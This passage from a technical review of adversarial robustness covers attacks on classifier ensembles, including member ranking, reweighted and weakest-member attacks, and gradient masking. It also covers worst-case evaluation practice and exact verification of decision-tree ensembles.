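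Two other attacks barely hurt the ensemble. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change by minimising distance and the attacker's loss together, and DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary as if the model were linear. Whichever member they attacked, the majority vote stayed at 97.78% or higher. Both attacks look for changes just large enough to fool the attacked member, so those changes are less likely to fool the other members. PGD's changes were about 60% of the original image's length in the ℓ2 norm, while the Carlini-Wagner changes were mostly between 10% and 15%. The one exception was on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, where DeepFool inputs built on the outside model cut the 14-member vote to 18.60%. Adding 14 members trained on irreversible transformations brought it back to 92.97%.

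The Carlini-Wagner results also show that standalone figures can mislead. The attack fooled "shift top left" on only 1,490 images, fewer than for any other member, so a ranking by standalone success would have put it last. Its inputs again had the highest transfer rate, 14.09%, but that rate counts only inputs that had already fooled the attacked member. Over all 5,000 images, inputs made against "shift top left" fooled each of the other models about 210 times on average, and inputs made against four other members did about as well. A tester should therefore choose the denominator before ranking members, and an attacker who must succeed on as many images as possible should use all the images.

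### How far to trust the ranking

Liao and colleagues write that they measure the accuracy of the other members on each candidate's adversarial inputs, but their printed algorithm computes the accuracy of the candidate itself. Ranking members by their own accuracy is close to random with PGD at this budget. The number of fooled images ranged only from 4,958 to 4,986, so in a sample of 100 the attack would fail on at most one image for most members. The text also has some wrong transfer rates. It gives 76.18% for "shift top left", where the table has 76.84%. For "shift bottom left" it gives 34.59%, which is that member's rate against a single other model, instead of its average of 53.19%.

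A sample of 100 images is enough to identify the best member when it leads by a wide margin. The standard error of a transfer rate on 100 images is at most five percentage points, even if the other models all fail on the same images, and "Shift top left" led the next member by almost ten points. Lower-ranked members often differed by less than one point, which is too little to detect with 100 images, but choosing the wrong one would lower the attacker's transfer rate only slightly.

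A member can also have higher average transfer but fool the ensemble less often. Suppose inputs built on member A fool all 13 other members on 30% of images and none on the rest, while inputs built on member B fool 5 of the 13 others on every image. B has the higher average transfer, 38% against 30%, but a majority vote of the 14 is correct on every input built on B and wrong on 30% of those built on A. A tester who has the whole ensemble can instead run the sample inputs through it and rank members by how often the joint decision is wrong.

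MNIST is an easy task, and all the members are small networks with the same design. The budget of 0.3 is also large, about 76 steps on the 255 scale, although MNIST digits are nearly black and white and tolerate more noise than photographs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an attack with a large budget may succeed simply by degrading the picture, which lowers accuracy in many models whether or not they share a weakness. They consider even 16/255 large for photographs, and recommend using 4/255 and testing only on images that every model classifies correctly before the attack.

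They also divide the transfer rate by the rate at which a direct attack fools the target. If inputs built on A fool B on 30% of images and a direct attack fools B on 40%, the normalised rate is 75%. The attacker cares about the 30%, since that is how often B will fail. The 75% is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether A and B share weaknesses, because the 30% partly reflects B's own robustness.

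### Merging the changes from every member

Liao and colleagues also built an attack that uses all the members. In each round, the attacker computes a separate small perturbation for every member that still answers correctly, merges these into one and applies it to the image. The attacker then removes the members that the new image fools. The rounds continue until no members remain or the length of the change reaches 30% of the image's length, again in the ℓ2 norm.

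They merged the changes proposed for each pixel in four ways, by taking the largest, the average, the value that most members agreed on, or a sum weighted by the transfer ranking. With 14 members, the weighted sum gives a weight of about 0.135 to each of the two best-ranked members and 0.061 to each of the others, so the ranking changes the mixture only slightly.

The merging rule had a large effect. With PGD as the base attack, averaging the perturbations left the majority vote with 15.32% accuracy and the weighted sum left 16.65%, but agreement left 68.09% and taking the largest perturbation left 90.40%. Averaging did slightly more damage than attacking "shift top left" alone, with a perturbation about half as long. Merging also made the weaker attacks useful. DeepFool had left the vote above 99% through any single member, but its merged version cut accuracy to 15.68%, and merged Carlini-Wagner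 cut it to 62.24%. Attacking one member was still stronger under two other ways of combining the members' outputs. With averaged logits, it left 10.54% accuracy, against 17.25% for the best merged PGD attack. With votes for the two likeliest classes, it left 11.76%, against 38.28%. These comparisons are uneven because the single-member attack used a larger perturbation.

Later attacks on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, keep the members' perturbations separate instead of merging them. In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, Tang, Wang and colleagues attack the members one at a time in random order and adjust each member's weight as they go. With a basic iterative attack on four source networks, their method fooled three adversarially trained networks outside the ensemble 49.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.4% for the usual method of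 fusing the four sources' logits.

### Why standalone weakness misleads

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (*Strength in Numbers*, 2018) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 as one ensemble, using adversarial examples built against all four together. They then attacked each member separately, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and increased the number of PGD steps until accuracy stopped falling. The members' robust accuracies were 34.4%, 43.9%, 38.7% and 23.7%. The ensemble's robust accuracy was 49.7% with averaged probabilities and 48.7% with averaged logits, both higher than its best member's.

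An attacker who ranked the members individually would choose the one with 23.7% robust accuracy. That member classifies only 49.0% of unaltered images correctly, while the ensemble classifies 87.6% correctly, so the ensemble outvotes most of that member's mistakes. Much of the member's apparent weakness is therefore ordinary error. The four members rank in the same order by accuracy on unaltered images as by robust accuracy, and each lost a similar share of its correct answers under attack, between 44% and 52%. The ensemble lost about 43%, hardly less than its best members, so most of its advantage came from classifying more unaltered images correctly.

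Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that members are more confident on the images where they are robust, which gives their correct answers more weight in the average, but they did not test this. It would fit the three-member example above, where the member easiest to fool could not change the averaged result. Joint training may matter too. Two networks trained as one ensemble kept 52% accuracy after 500 steps of PGD, against 47% for two trained separately and then averaged. Members trained together need not do well alone, so their individual scores are weak evidence of the ensemble's robustness.

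An ensemble can also do worse than its members. For network intrusion detectors, which classify traffic as normal or malicious, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that ensembles had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of 0.87 under transferred attacks. A neural network and a set of boosted decision trees each scored higher on their own. The members' standalone scores therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the ensemble's robustness.

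Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, point out that an input that fools only one of two members can still fool their average if that member is wrong with high confidence and the other is right with low confidence. Under averaging, a member that is easy to push to an extreme score can therefore be a good target even if the inputs that fool it do not transfer to the other members.

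### Larger models

The 2025 and 2026 studies of larger models test the assumptions behind these rankings, but they don't test Liao and colleagues' full procedure, which ranks an ensemble's members and then attacks the ensemble through the top one. Most measure how well inputs built on one model, the source, transfer to separate target models.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) test standalone ranking most directly, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy and picked one at random from each tenth of the list as a source. They then used nine attacks to craft inputs on each source and tested those inputs on all the other defended models. The correlation between a source's own robustness and the success of the inputs crafted on it ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With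 only ten sources, correlations of that size can arise by chance. A modest link remains possible, but an attacker has no good reason to sort by robustness.

It mattered more whether the source and target were both defended or both undefended. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. On average, inputs built on undefended sources raised the error of undefended targets by 71.43 percentage points, while those built on defended sources raised it by 14.72 to 22.23 points. Against defended targets, undefended sources raised error by 2.54 points and defended sources by 7.15 to 9.00. The least robust of the three defended sources did worst on average, but it was the best one for four of the nine attacks. Attackers should therefore rank members with the attack they plan to use. In a mixed ensemble, the best source probably resembles the members that hold most of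 the votes.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a stronger advantage for sources that are hard to fool. They trained each of four ImageNet architectures both normally and on adversarial examples, then used the resulting models as sources against larger models. Adversarially trained targets kept 13.16% accuracy against inputs from adversarially trained sources and 48.09% against inputs from normally trained ones. Choosing by standalone ranking from an ensemble with both kinds of member would tend to select a normally trained one, which is the worse source against the robust members.

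The two studies disagree about normally trained targets. Awad and colleagues found that robust sources did better against these targets too, reducing their accuracy to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for undefended sources. Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended sources did far better. Awad and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, four times the ImageNet budget in the other study, so some of their result may come from the general damage to pictures that Wang and colleagues warn about. The accuracy figures from Awad and colleagues also include images that a target gets wrong without any attack.

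Size and architecture are poor guides to the best source. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), inputs built on ResNet-18 transferred better than those built on the much deeper ResNet-101 against at least seven target models. Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly between a robust and a non-robust model of the same architecture, and more strongly between robust models of different architectures. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), attacks that combine several sources work consistently against convolutional networks but less predictably against transformers, so a ranking averaged over a mixed ensemble can hide a member that rarely fails.

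Wang and colleagues also tested purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. They kept the classifier fixed and built their inputs through a single diffusion-based purifier. At a budget of 4/255, these inputs succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers. Inputs built through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers, so here too the easiest member to defeat was a poor choice of source.

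Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found similar evidence in distilled language models. When they trained a pool of ten small models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the number of distinct attacks needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' average resistance to individual attacks fell by 5.3%. The shared weakness also appeared earlier in training, after 0.05 passes through the data, whereas individual resistance did not drop significantly until 0.15.

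## Choosing the member again at every step

An attacker who picks one member in advance keeps attacking it even after it has changed its answer. An attacker who can see every member can instead choose the target again at each step, based on how each member responds to the current image. Most testers first run PGD on the ensemble's combined output, which is simpler but has repeatedly made ensemble defences look stronger than they are.

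### Why the combined output is a poor target

Yu and colleagues trace the overestimates to two causes: members' gradients can cancel, and some combining rules hide gradients.

Suppose three equally weighted members, D, E and F, average their probabilities in a two-class problem. D and E each give the true class 0.60 and F gives it 0.45, so the mean is 0.55 and the ensemble is right. Brightening one patch by *t* lowers D's logit gap by 2*t*, raises E's by 2*t* and leaves F's unchanged. At the original image, the effects on the mean cancel, so the gradient is zero and the patch looks useless. But at *t* = 2, D's probability drops to 0.03, while E's rises only to 0.99 because it cannot go above 1. The mean is then 0.49 and the ensemble is wrong.

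PGD works in this small example if it starts from a random point, because the two effects cancel exactly only at the original image. On a real image, the members' gradients may point in different directions on thousands of pixels, and the gradient that remains after they partly cancel can be a poor guide.

Some defences encourage this conflict in training. ADP (Adaptive Diversity Promoting) trains members to differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. GAL (Gradient Alignment Loss) penalises members whose gradients point the same way, and TRS (Transferability Reduced Smooth) adds a penalty that keeps each member's loss smooth. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial images built against the others. These methods are several years old but still in use. *Two is Better than One* (2025), for example, builds compact ensembles with the ADP, GAL and DVERGE training losses.

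Softmax can shrink a member's gradient even when the members' gradients don't cancel. In a two-class problem, a small change in a member's logit gap changes its probability *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.197 for a logit gap of 1 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10, more than 4,000 times smaller. The confident member therefore contributes very little to the gradient of the average probability, even if a small change to the image would change its logits a lot.

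A tiny change to the image almost never changes a majority vote, so the vote's gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the attacker has to optimise a substitute.

### Three defences that fell to simpler objectives

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were ensembles.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among three models that store their weights and activations at different numerical precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three probability vectors and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. They tried this objective first because it was simple, although they knew it did not match the defence, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three models.

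Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, assigns each class a string of bits, trains one member to predict each bit and returns the class whose string best fits the members' outputs. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.031. Their code passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked the margin directly, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarted five times and kept any successful image found along the way, which reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

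The original evaluation of ADP ran its attacks for only 10 steps, which was too few, and reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps did not help. Three repetitions of the attack brought it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions.

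### Attacking the least confident member that is still right

None of these attacks chose between members. Devvrit and colleagues, who were studying majority votes, proposed a rule for choosing. Their "weakest-attacked" method can use any attack that works in small steps:

1. Run the current image through every member, and stop if the majority vote is already wrong.
2. Among the members that still pick the true class, find the one that gives it the lowest probability.
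3. Take one small step of the chosen attack against that member alone.
4. Bring the image back inside the budget if the step has taken it outside, and start again.

Each step needs an output from every member but a gradient from only one.

They illustrate the method with three models, m1, m2 and m3. m3 is already wrong, and m1 and m2 are right. Suppose m1 gives the true class a probability of 0.55 and m2 gives it 0.60. The attacker takes one step against m1 and runs the new image through all three models. m1 and m2 are still right, but m2 now gives the true class the lower probability, say 0.51 against m1's 0.53, because the step happened to lower m2's probability more than m1's. The attacker takes the next step against m2, and continues this way until m1 or m2 is wrong or the steps run out. An attacker who only targeted m1 would have missed that m2 was closer to changing its vote.

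The rule works better against majority votes than against averaged probabilities. In the example with D, E and F, F is already wrong, so under a majority vote the attacker only needs to fool D, which takes a *t* just above 0.2. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the mean at that point is still about 0.55, so the attack must continue. E is now the only member that is right, so the rule selects E, and the best step against E darkens the patch and undoes the progress against D.

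Devvrit and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03. Their main ensemble combined three networks, each trained on adversarial examples by a different method: TRADES, MART and the standard PGD-based method. Their strongest attack was based on AutoAttack, a widely used fixed suite of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these as two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. Devvrit and colleagues kept only the two PGD versions, since the other two fooled the ensemble on just one more image in a sample of 1,000.

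The vote kept 65.22% robust accuracy when AutoAttack targeted the members' summed logits, but only 57.32% when it targeted the weakest member at each step. The gap was smaller for three differently initialised TRADES networks, 58.85% against 54.9%, which suggests that the choice of target matters more when members differ more.

Part of the reason is that an image can fool the summed logits without fooling the vote. On images attacked through the summed logits, the TRADES network was still right 65.5% of the time and the MART network 66.8%, but the PGD-trained network only 48.8%. The attack had mostly changed one member's logits enough to outweigh the other two.

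But attacking the weakest member does not always work best. Devvrit and colleagues compared the two targets on eight ensembles, using plain PGD and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary. In the table, T, M and P stand for members trained with TRADES, MART and PGD, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Members | PGD on summed logits | PGD on weakest member | FAB on summed logits | FAB on weakest member |
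|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 57.18% | 58.88% | 70.10% | 57.14% |
| M, M, M | 57.40% | 60.93% | 69.17% | 57.00% |
| P, P, P | 55.10% | 54.15% | 70.37% | 55.67% |
| T, T, M | 57.74% | 61.78% | 70.30% | 58.39% |
| T, T, P | 62.82% | 59.80% | 76.92% | 58.20% |
| M, M, T | 58.22% | 61.44% | 69.69% | 57.47% |
| M, M, P | 65.28% | 61.79% | 76.79% | 57.69% |
| P, M, T | 63.18% | 63.29% | 77.05% | 59.63% |

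With PGD, the summed logits were the better target for five of the eight ensembles, though for the last of these by only 0.11 points. With FAB, the weakest member was the better target every time, by 12 to 19 points. The difference probably comes from when each attack stops. FAB looks for the point where the prediction from the summed logits just changes, and most members may still be right there. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, so it tends to fool more members. This could also explain why plain PGD on the summed logits reduced the P, M, T ensemble's accuracy to 63.18%, while the supposedly stronger AutoAttack reduced it only to 65.22%.

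Devvrit and colleagues also tried attacking only enough members to form a majority. For three members, they attacked each of the three pairs and kept the best result, which left 60.59% accuracy on the P, M, T ensemble. The number of subsets grows quickly with the size of the ensemble. With 15 members, there are 6,435 groups of eight.

### Weighting members by their influence

The weakest-attacked method picks one member per step and ignores how much that member matters to the joint decision. MORA, the model-reweighing attack of Yu and colleagues, attacks all the members at once and gives each a weight. Let *k* be a member's margin in logits and *K* the ensemble's margin, in logits or probabilities depending on the combining rule. The member's weight is

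λ = ∂K/∂k if the member is still right, and 0 if it is already wrong.

The weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes as the member's margin changes. It doesn't depend on how sensitive the member is to changes in the image.

| Combining rule | Weight of a member that is still right |
|---|---|
| Averaged logits | 1 |
| Averaged probabilities | s_r(1 + s_y − s_r) / (τM) |
| Majority vote | the same formula, usually with a different τ |

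Here M is the number of members, and s_y and s_r are the member's probabilities for the true class and its strongest rival. The attacker computes these probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature τ and then applying softmax. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one close to 0 turns them into something like a vote. If the ensemble averages probabilities, τ = 1 gives the exact slope. A vote has no slope, so the attacker has to use a softened version.

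With two classes, s_r = 1 − s_y and the weight becomes 2·s_y·s_r/(τM), which is proportional to the product of the two probabilities. With more classes, the formula gives the slope when the rival's logit rises and the true class's logit stays fixed. If the true class's logit falls instead, the slope is s_y(1 + s_r − s_y)/(τM). For example, if the true class has probability 0.5 and its rival 0.1, the two slopes are 0.14 and 0.30 before division by τM. Anyone who reimplements the attack for many classes should check which slope they are using.

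A, B and C, the three members from the discussion of combining rules, have true-class probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55. At τ = 1 the products are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.2475, so A gets 18% of the total weight, B 32% and C 50%.

This ranking is the reverse of the one for full control, under which C was the only member that could not flip the averaged decision, because the slope describes only the next small step. C is near the steepest part of the softmax curve, so a small push on its logits lowers the mean quickly at first, but its probability can fall by only 0.55, while A's can fall by 0.90. Pushing A lowers the mean slowly at first and faster later, as its product rises to 0.21 at a probability of 0.70 and 0.25 at 0.50.

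Giving fooled members zero weight causes a related problem. MORA drops a member at a probability of 0.50, where its slope is greatest. This works when the ensemble votes, since the member's vote has already changed, but when the ensemble averages probabilities, pushing the member further would still help. If the attacker stops pushing B and C once they reach 0.50, A must also fall to 0.50 before the ensemble fails.

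MORA partly makes up for this by mixing the weighted members with the ensemble's own output. The attacker maximises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, computed on the scores

β · norm(Σ λz) + (1 − β) · norm(z_E),

where z stands for each member's logits, z_E for the ensemble's output, and norm divides a set of scores by its own margin, so that neither term swamps the other. The sum uses the members' logits directly and treats the weights as constants, which keeps the softmax from hiding gradients. Setting β to 0 leaves only the ensemble's output, and setting it to 1 leaves only the weighted members. The standard version runs 100 steps at each of five values of β from 0 to 1.

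Yu and colleagues set τ to 5 for averaged probabilities and 10 for votes, because higher temperatures often sped up the search. At τ = 5, A, B and C each receive between 32% and 34% of the weight, so the preference for C almost disappears. The temperature matters more when members differ widely in confidence. At τ = 1, a member with a logit gap of 1 has more than 4,000 times the weight of one with a gap of 10, but at τ = 5 it has only about 2.4 times the weight.

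### What the reweighted attack found

Yu and colleagues tested the four diversity defences on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255. All the members were small ResNet-20 networks, and each ensemble in the table below averages its members' probabilities. The MORA column gives results for the longer version of the attack, which also targets each of the nine wrong classes.

| Defence | Members | Defence's own evaluation | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA, 1,400 steps |
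|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 5 | 25.14% | 7.10% | 2.18% | 0.67% |
| GAL | 8 | 56.31% | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| TRS | 8 | 23.64% | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 47.42% | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.63% | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |

The GAL ensemble lost half of its claimed robustness, which PGD alone had barely reduced. ADP had almost no robustness to begin with, as Tramèr and colleagues had already shown. DVERGE with eight members hardly changed at this budget, but it did at larger ones, where its accuracy under MORA was 16.94% at 0.02 and 2.34% at 0.03.

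DVERGE also shows that blocking transfer between members does not make an ensemble robust. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, built adversarial images against each member of a three-member ensemble at a budget of 0.03 and tried them on the other two. Only 3% to 6% transferred, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. MORA still cut the accuracy of a three-member DVERGE ensemble to 0.00% at the same budget, since it can look for one image that fools several members at once. *DVERGE* had already reported low white-box robustness and recommended combining the method with adversarial training.

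Successful attacks often fooled only a minority of the members. Ensembles of eight gave wrong answers with only three members fooled when they averaged probabilities, and with only two fooled when they averaged logits. With averaged probabilities, three completely wrong members are enough if the other five have an average gap below 0.6.

An attacker must fool at least half the members to beat a vote, but voting was usually the least robust rule in these tests. DVERGE with eight members kept 46.10% accuracy with voting, 55.57% with averaged probabilities and 60.49% with averaged logits. Devvrit and colleagues found the opposite for an ensemble of TRADES, MART and PGD-trained members, which kept about 57.4% with voting and 51.9% with summed logits. One of their three members was clearly easier to fool than the others, and a vote limits the harm that one member can do. The members in Yu and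 colleagues' ensembles were more alike, so this protection mattered less. A tester can therefore learn little about robustness from the number of members that must fail without knowing how hard it is to make that many fail together.

MORA's strength came mainly from parts other than its weights. Yu and colleagues added its parts to PGD one by one. On the eight-member GAL ensemble with averaged probabilities, the largest gain came from a step size that starts large and shrinks, which cut accuracy from 50.53% to 37.17%. Attacking the members' logits directly brought it to 30.51%, and the weights lowered it only from 29.71% to 28.50%. On all twelve ensembles that averaged probabilities, the weights lowered accuracy by at most about two points. They mattered more for ensembles that vote, lowering accuracy by 6 to 9 points on every DVERGE ensemble and on the two larger GAL ensembles. With averaged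 logits they made almost no difference. A tester with little time should therefore tune the step size and expose the members' logits before working on the weights, unless the ensemble votes.

MORA was not always the strongest attack either. With 500 steps, it reduced the accuracy of a five-member GAL ensemble with averaged logits to 22.24%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 20.24%. On adversarially trained ensembles that averaged probabilities, the two attacks performed almost equally well. The 500-step version of MORA took up to 2.8 hours on one GPU for the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

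### Signs that a test has failed

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The simplest way to check whether the bound is loose is to strengthen the attack. If more steps, a larger step size or more restarts still lower the accuracy, the attack had not converged, as with ADP. If a different objective lowers it, as with the summed logits and the weakest member, the first objective did not match the ensemble's decision well.

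Another check is to attack with a very large budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The error-correcting ensemble appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. The paper that proposed it took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues took the same curve as proof of gradient masking. They also found it suspicious that ADP seemed to beat a strong adversarially trained model, and that PGD did worse from random starting points than from the original image.

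A transfer attack should also never beat a white-box attack. The attacker with full access could have used the transferred images, so if they work better, the white-box search has missed them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used this check against a defence that builds an ensemble inside one network. The defence feeds the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and attaches a classifier to each of several inner layers. It combines the classifiers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of its scores, then subtracts from each class its highest remaining score across classifiers, and returns the third-highest result for each class.

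On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack left this defence with 61.8% accuracy, and 500 steps of PGD left 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, built adversarial images against that copy and tried them on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradients. Averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and more steps and a margin-based loss lowered it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, so these figures are uncertain by several points, but the drop is far larger.

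Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack itself. The evaluator replaces the model's last layer and retrains it so that every input has a nearby adversarial example, then runs the attack on the altered model. An attack that fails to find the example is too weak to trust. The defence's original attack passed this test only 60% of the time.

Gradients are an even less reliable guide to tree ensembles. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, on phishing and network-intrusion data. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input, made XGBoost look highly robust, but Square Attack showed that it was not. A tree's output is flat between its thresholds, so small changes to the input usually don't affect it. HopSkipJump, which searches along the decision boundary, also overstated XGBoost's robustness, with robustness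 index scores 0.29 and 0.51 higher than Square Attack's on the two datasets. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* lists attack type and evaluation protocol among the likely reasons that earlier studies of ensemble intrusion detectors disagree.

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS, an attack that sees only the ensemble's final answers, on about 2,500 images. Their P, M, T ensemble kept 62.57% accuracy, compared with 57.32% under their best white-box attack. This result shows no sign of gradient masking, but another attack could still lower the accuracy further.

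A bug can also make an attack look too strong. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation reported near-zero accuracy because each stage of the attack measured its budget from the image that the previous stage had produced, so the total change kept growing. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the allowed budget. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate script that used the original defence and data. A tester who combines attacks on several members should do the same, because this error can occur each time the target changes.

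### Reporting the worst case for each input

Different attacks fail on different images, so an evaluator should run several and count an image as robust only if the ensemble classifies it correctly under all of them. This is stricter than reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% accuracy. If they fool the same images, combined accuracy is 60%, but if they fool no images in common, it is 20%. On the CrossMax defence, Zhang and colleagues' two best attacks left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy, and taking the worse outcome for each image left 10.9%. Yang and colleagues applied the same rule to their transfer tests, counting an image as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 of its adversarial versions.

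The attacks should have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues note that similar attacks, such as PGD and its close variants, tend to fail together, so running several adds little. A reasonable pool for an ensemble would include PGD on the summed logits, the weakest-attacked method, MORA with the weights for the actual combining rule, an attack that uses no gradients, and images transferred from single members. The evaluator must judge every image by the ensemble's real decision, whatever objective the attack used.

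*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to all budgets at once. It uses attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a model, and for each input it keeps the smallest change *d*(x) that any attack in the pool finds. The robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of inputs with *d*(x) above ε. Across all budgets, this gives a curve that the paper calls the attack frontier. An attack outside the pool might still find a smaller change.

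Running every attack at full length takes a lot of compute, so one can choose a subset by repeatedly adding whichever attack, at whichever length, moves the curve furthest towards the frontier per extra query. On 13 defences not used to choose the attacks, the subsets chosen this way matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under the ℓ2 norm and on up to 10 under ℓ∞. These tests were not specific to ensembles, so the best mix for an ensemble could differ.

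The curve also guards against a misleading choice of budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking when the budget changed. DVERGE with eight members would look strong if a report tested budgets only up to 0.01, and nearly useless if it tested only 0.03.

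## Computing the cheapest set of members exactly

When an attack such as MORA fails, a stronger one might still succeed. For some ensembles, a tester can settle the question by calculating the smallest change that flips the joint decision. Researchers have done this for decision trees with widely separated thresholds, and for models that each learn from a separate part of the training data. In the simplest cases, the attacker does best by starting with the members that take the smallest changes to flip.

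### When the cheapest members are the right targets

Suppose the members vote, and the attacker must fool at least *q* of them. Let c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … be the costs of fooling each member alone, in increasing order. Attacking the *q* cheapest members is optimal, and costs c₁ + … + c_q in total, if:

- every fooled member counts equally towards the result;
- no part of the change helps to fool more than one member;
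- an attack on one member still works after the attacker adds an attack on another.

The second condition means that the costs of attacking individual members add up, so no successful attack can cost less than the total for the *q* cheapest members. The third means that the attacker can combine the attacks on those *q* members at exactly that total cost.

If one change can fool several members, the total change needed to fool them all may be less than the sum of the changes needed to fool each one. For example, if raising a feature by 1 fools one member and raising it by 1.5 fools another, raising it by 1.5 fools both, although the separate changes add up to 2.5. If the attacks interfere with each other, the total may be more than the sum, or there may be no successful attack. Both usually happen when the members are networks that take the same image as input.

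A weaker bound that always holds is that fooling *q* members takes at least c_q, because any group of *q* members includes one that takes at least that much to fool. A tester who certifies members one at a time relies on this bound, which Jonas and Evans found almost useless for majority votes in large ensembles.

### Why a general tree ensemble is hard to check

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of comparisons, such as whether feature 1 is at most 10, and ends at a leaf that gives the class. Each leaf accepts a range of values for each feature. To find the smallest change that makes a single tree misclassify an input, the tester looks at every leaf with a wrong class and adds up how far each feature has to move to be inside its range. The tester then picks the leaf with the smallest total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*,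 showed that this takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that the problem is NP-complete for many trees together. No known method solves every such case in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble, even if each tree makes only one comparison.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, give an example in which an attacker can fool two of three voting trees separately but not together. The trees split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. The input's value is 11, all three trees classify it correctly, and the attacker may change it by up to 2, to anywhere from 9 to 13. Lowering the value to 10 fools the first tree and raising it above 12 fools the second, but no value does both. The third tree's threshold is out of reach, so at least two trees always answer correctly and the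 majority vote stays correct. A tester who checked the trees separately would find that two of them can fail within the budget, and might wrongly conclude that the vote can fail too.

A complete check therefore has to establish which leaves the attacker can reach together. With *K* trees of *n* leaves each, there are up to n^K combinations. Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem by drawing a point for every leaf the attacker can reach and connecting two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all of them share a common region, so checking pairs is enough. The attacker can reach a combination of one leaf from each tree exactly when every pair of its leaves is connected, which makes the combination a clique.

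Searching the cliques is fast when there are few trees or few features, but otherwise their number can grow exponentially. For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the size of the smallest successful attack. On an ensemble of 200 trees trained to resist attacks on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, they could verify 78% of the test images in 12.6 seconds each, while an exact method based on integer programming took about ten minutes per image. Exact checks remain slow for ordinary ensembles. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially with model size, and that random forests took roughly ten times as long as boosted trees.

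### Large-spread ensembles

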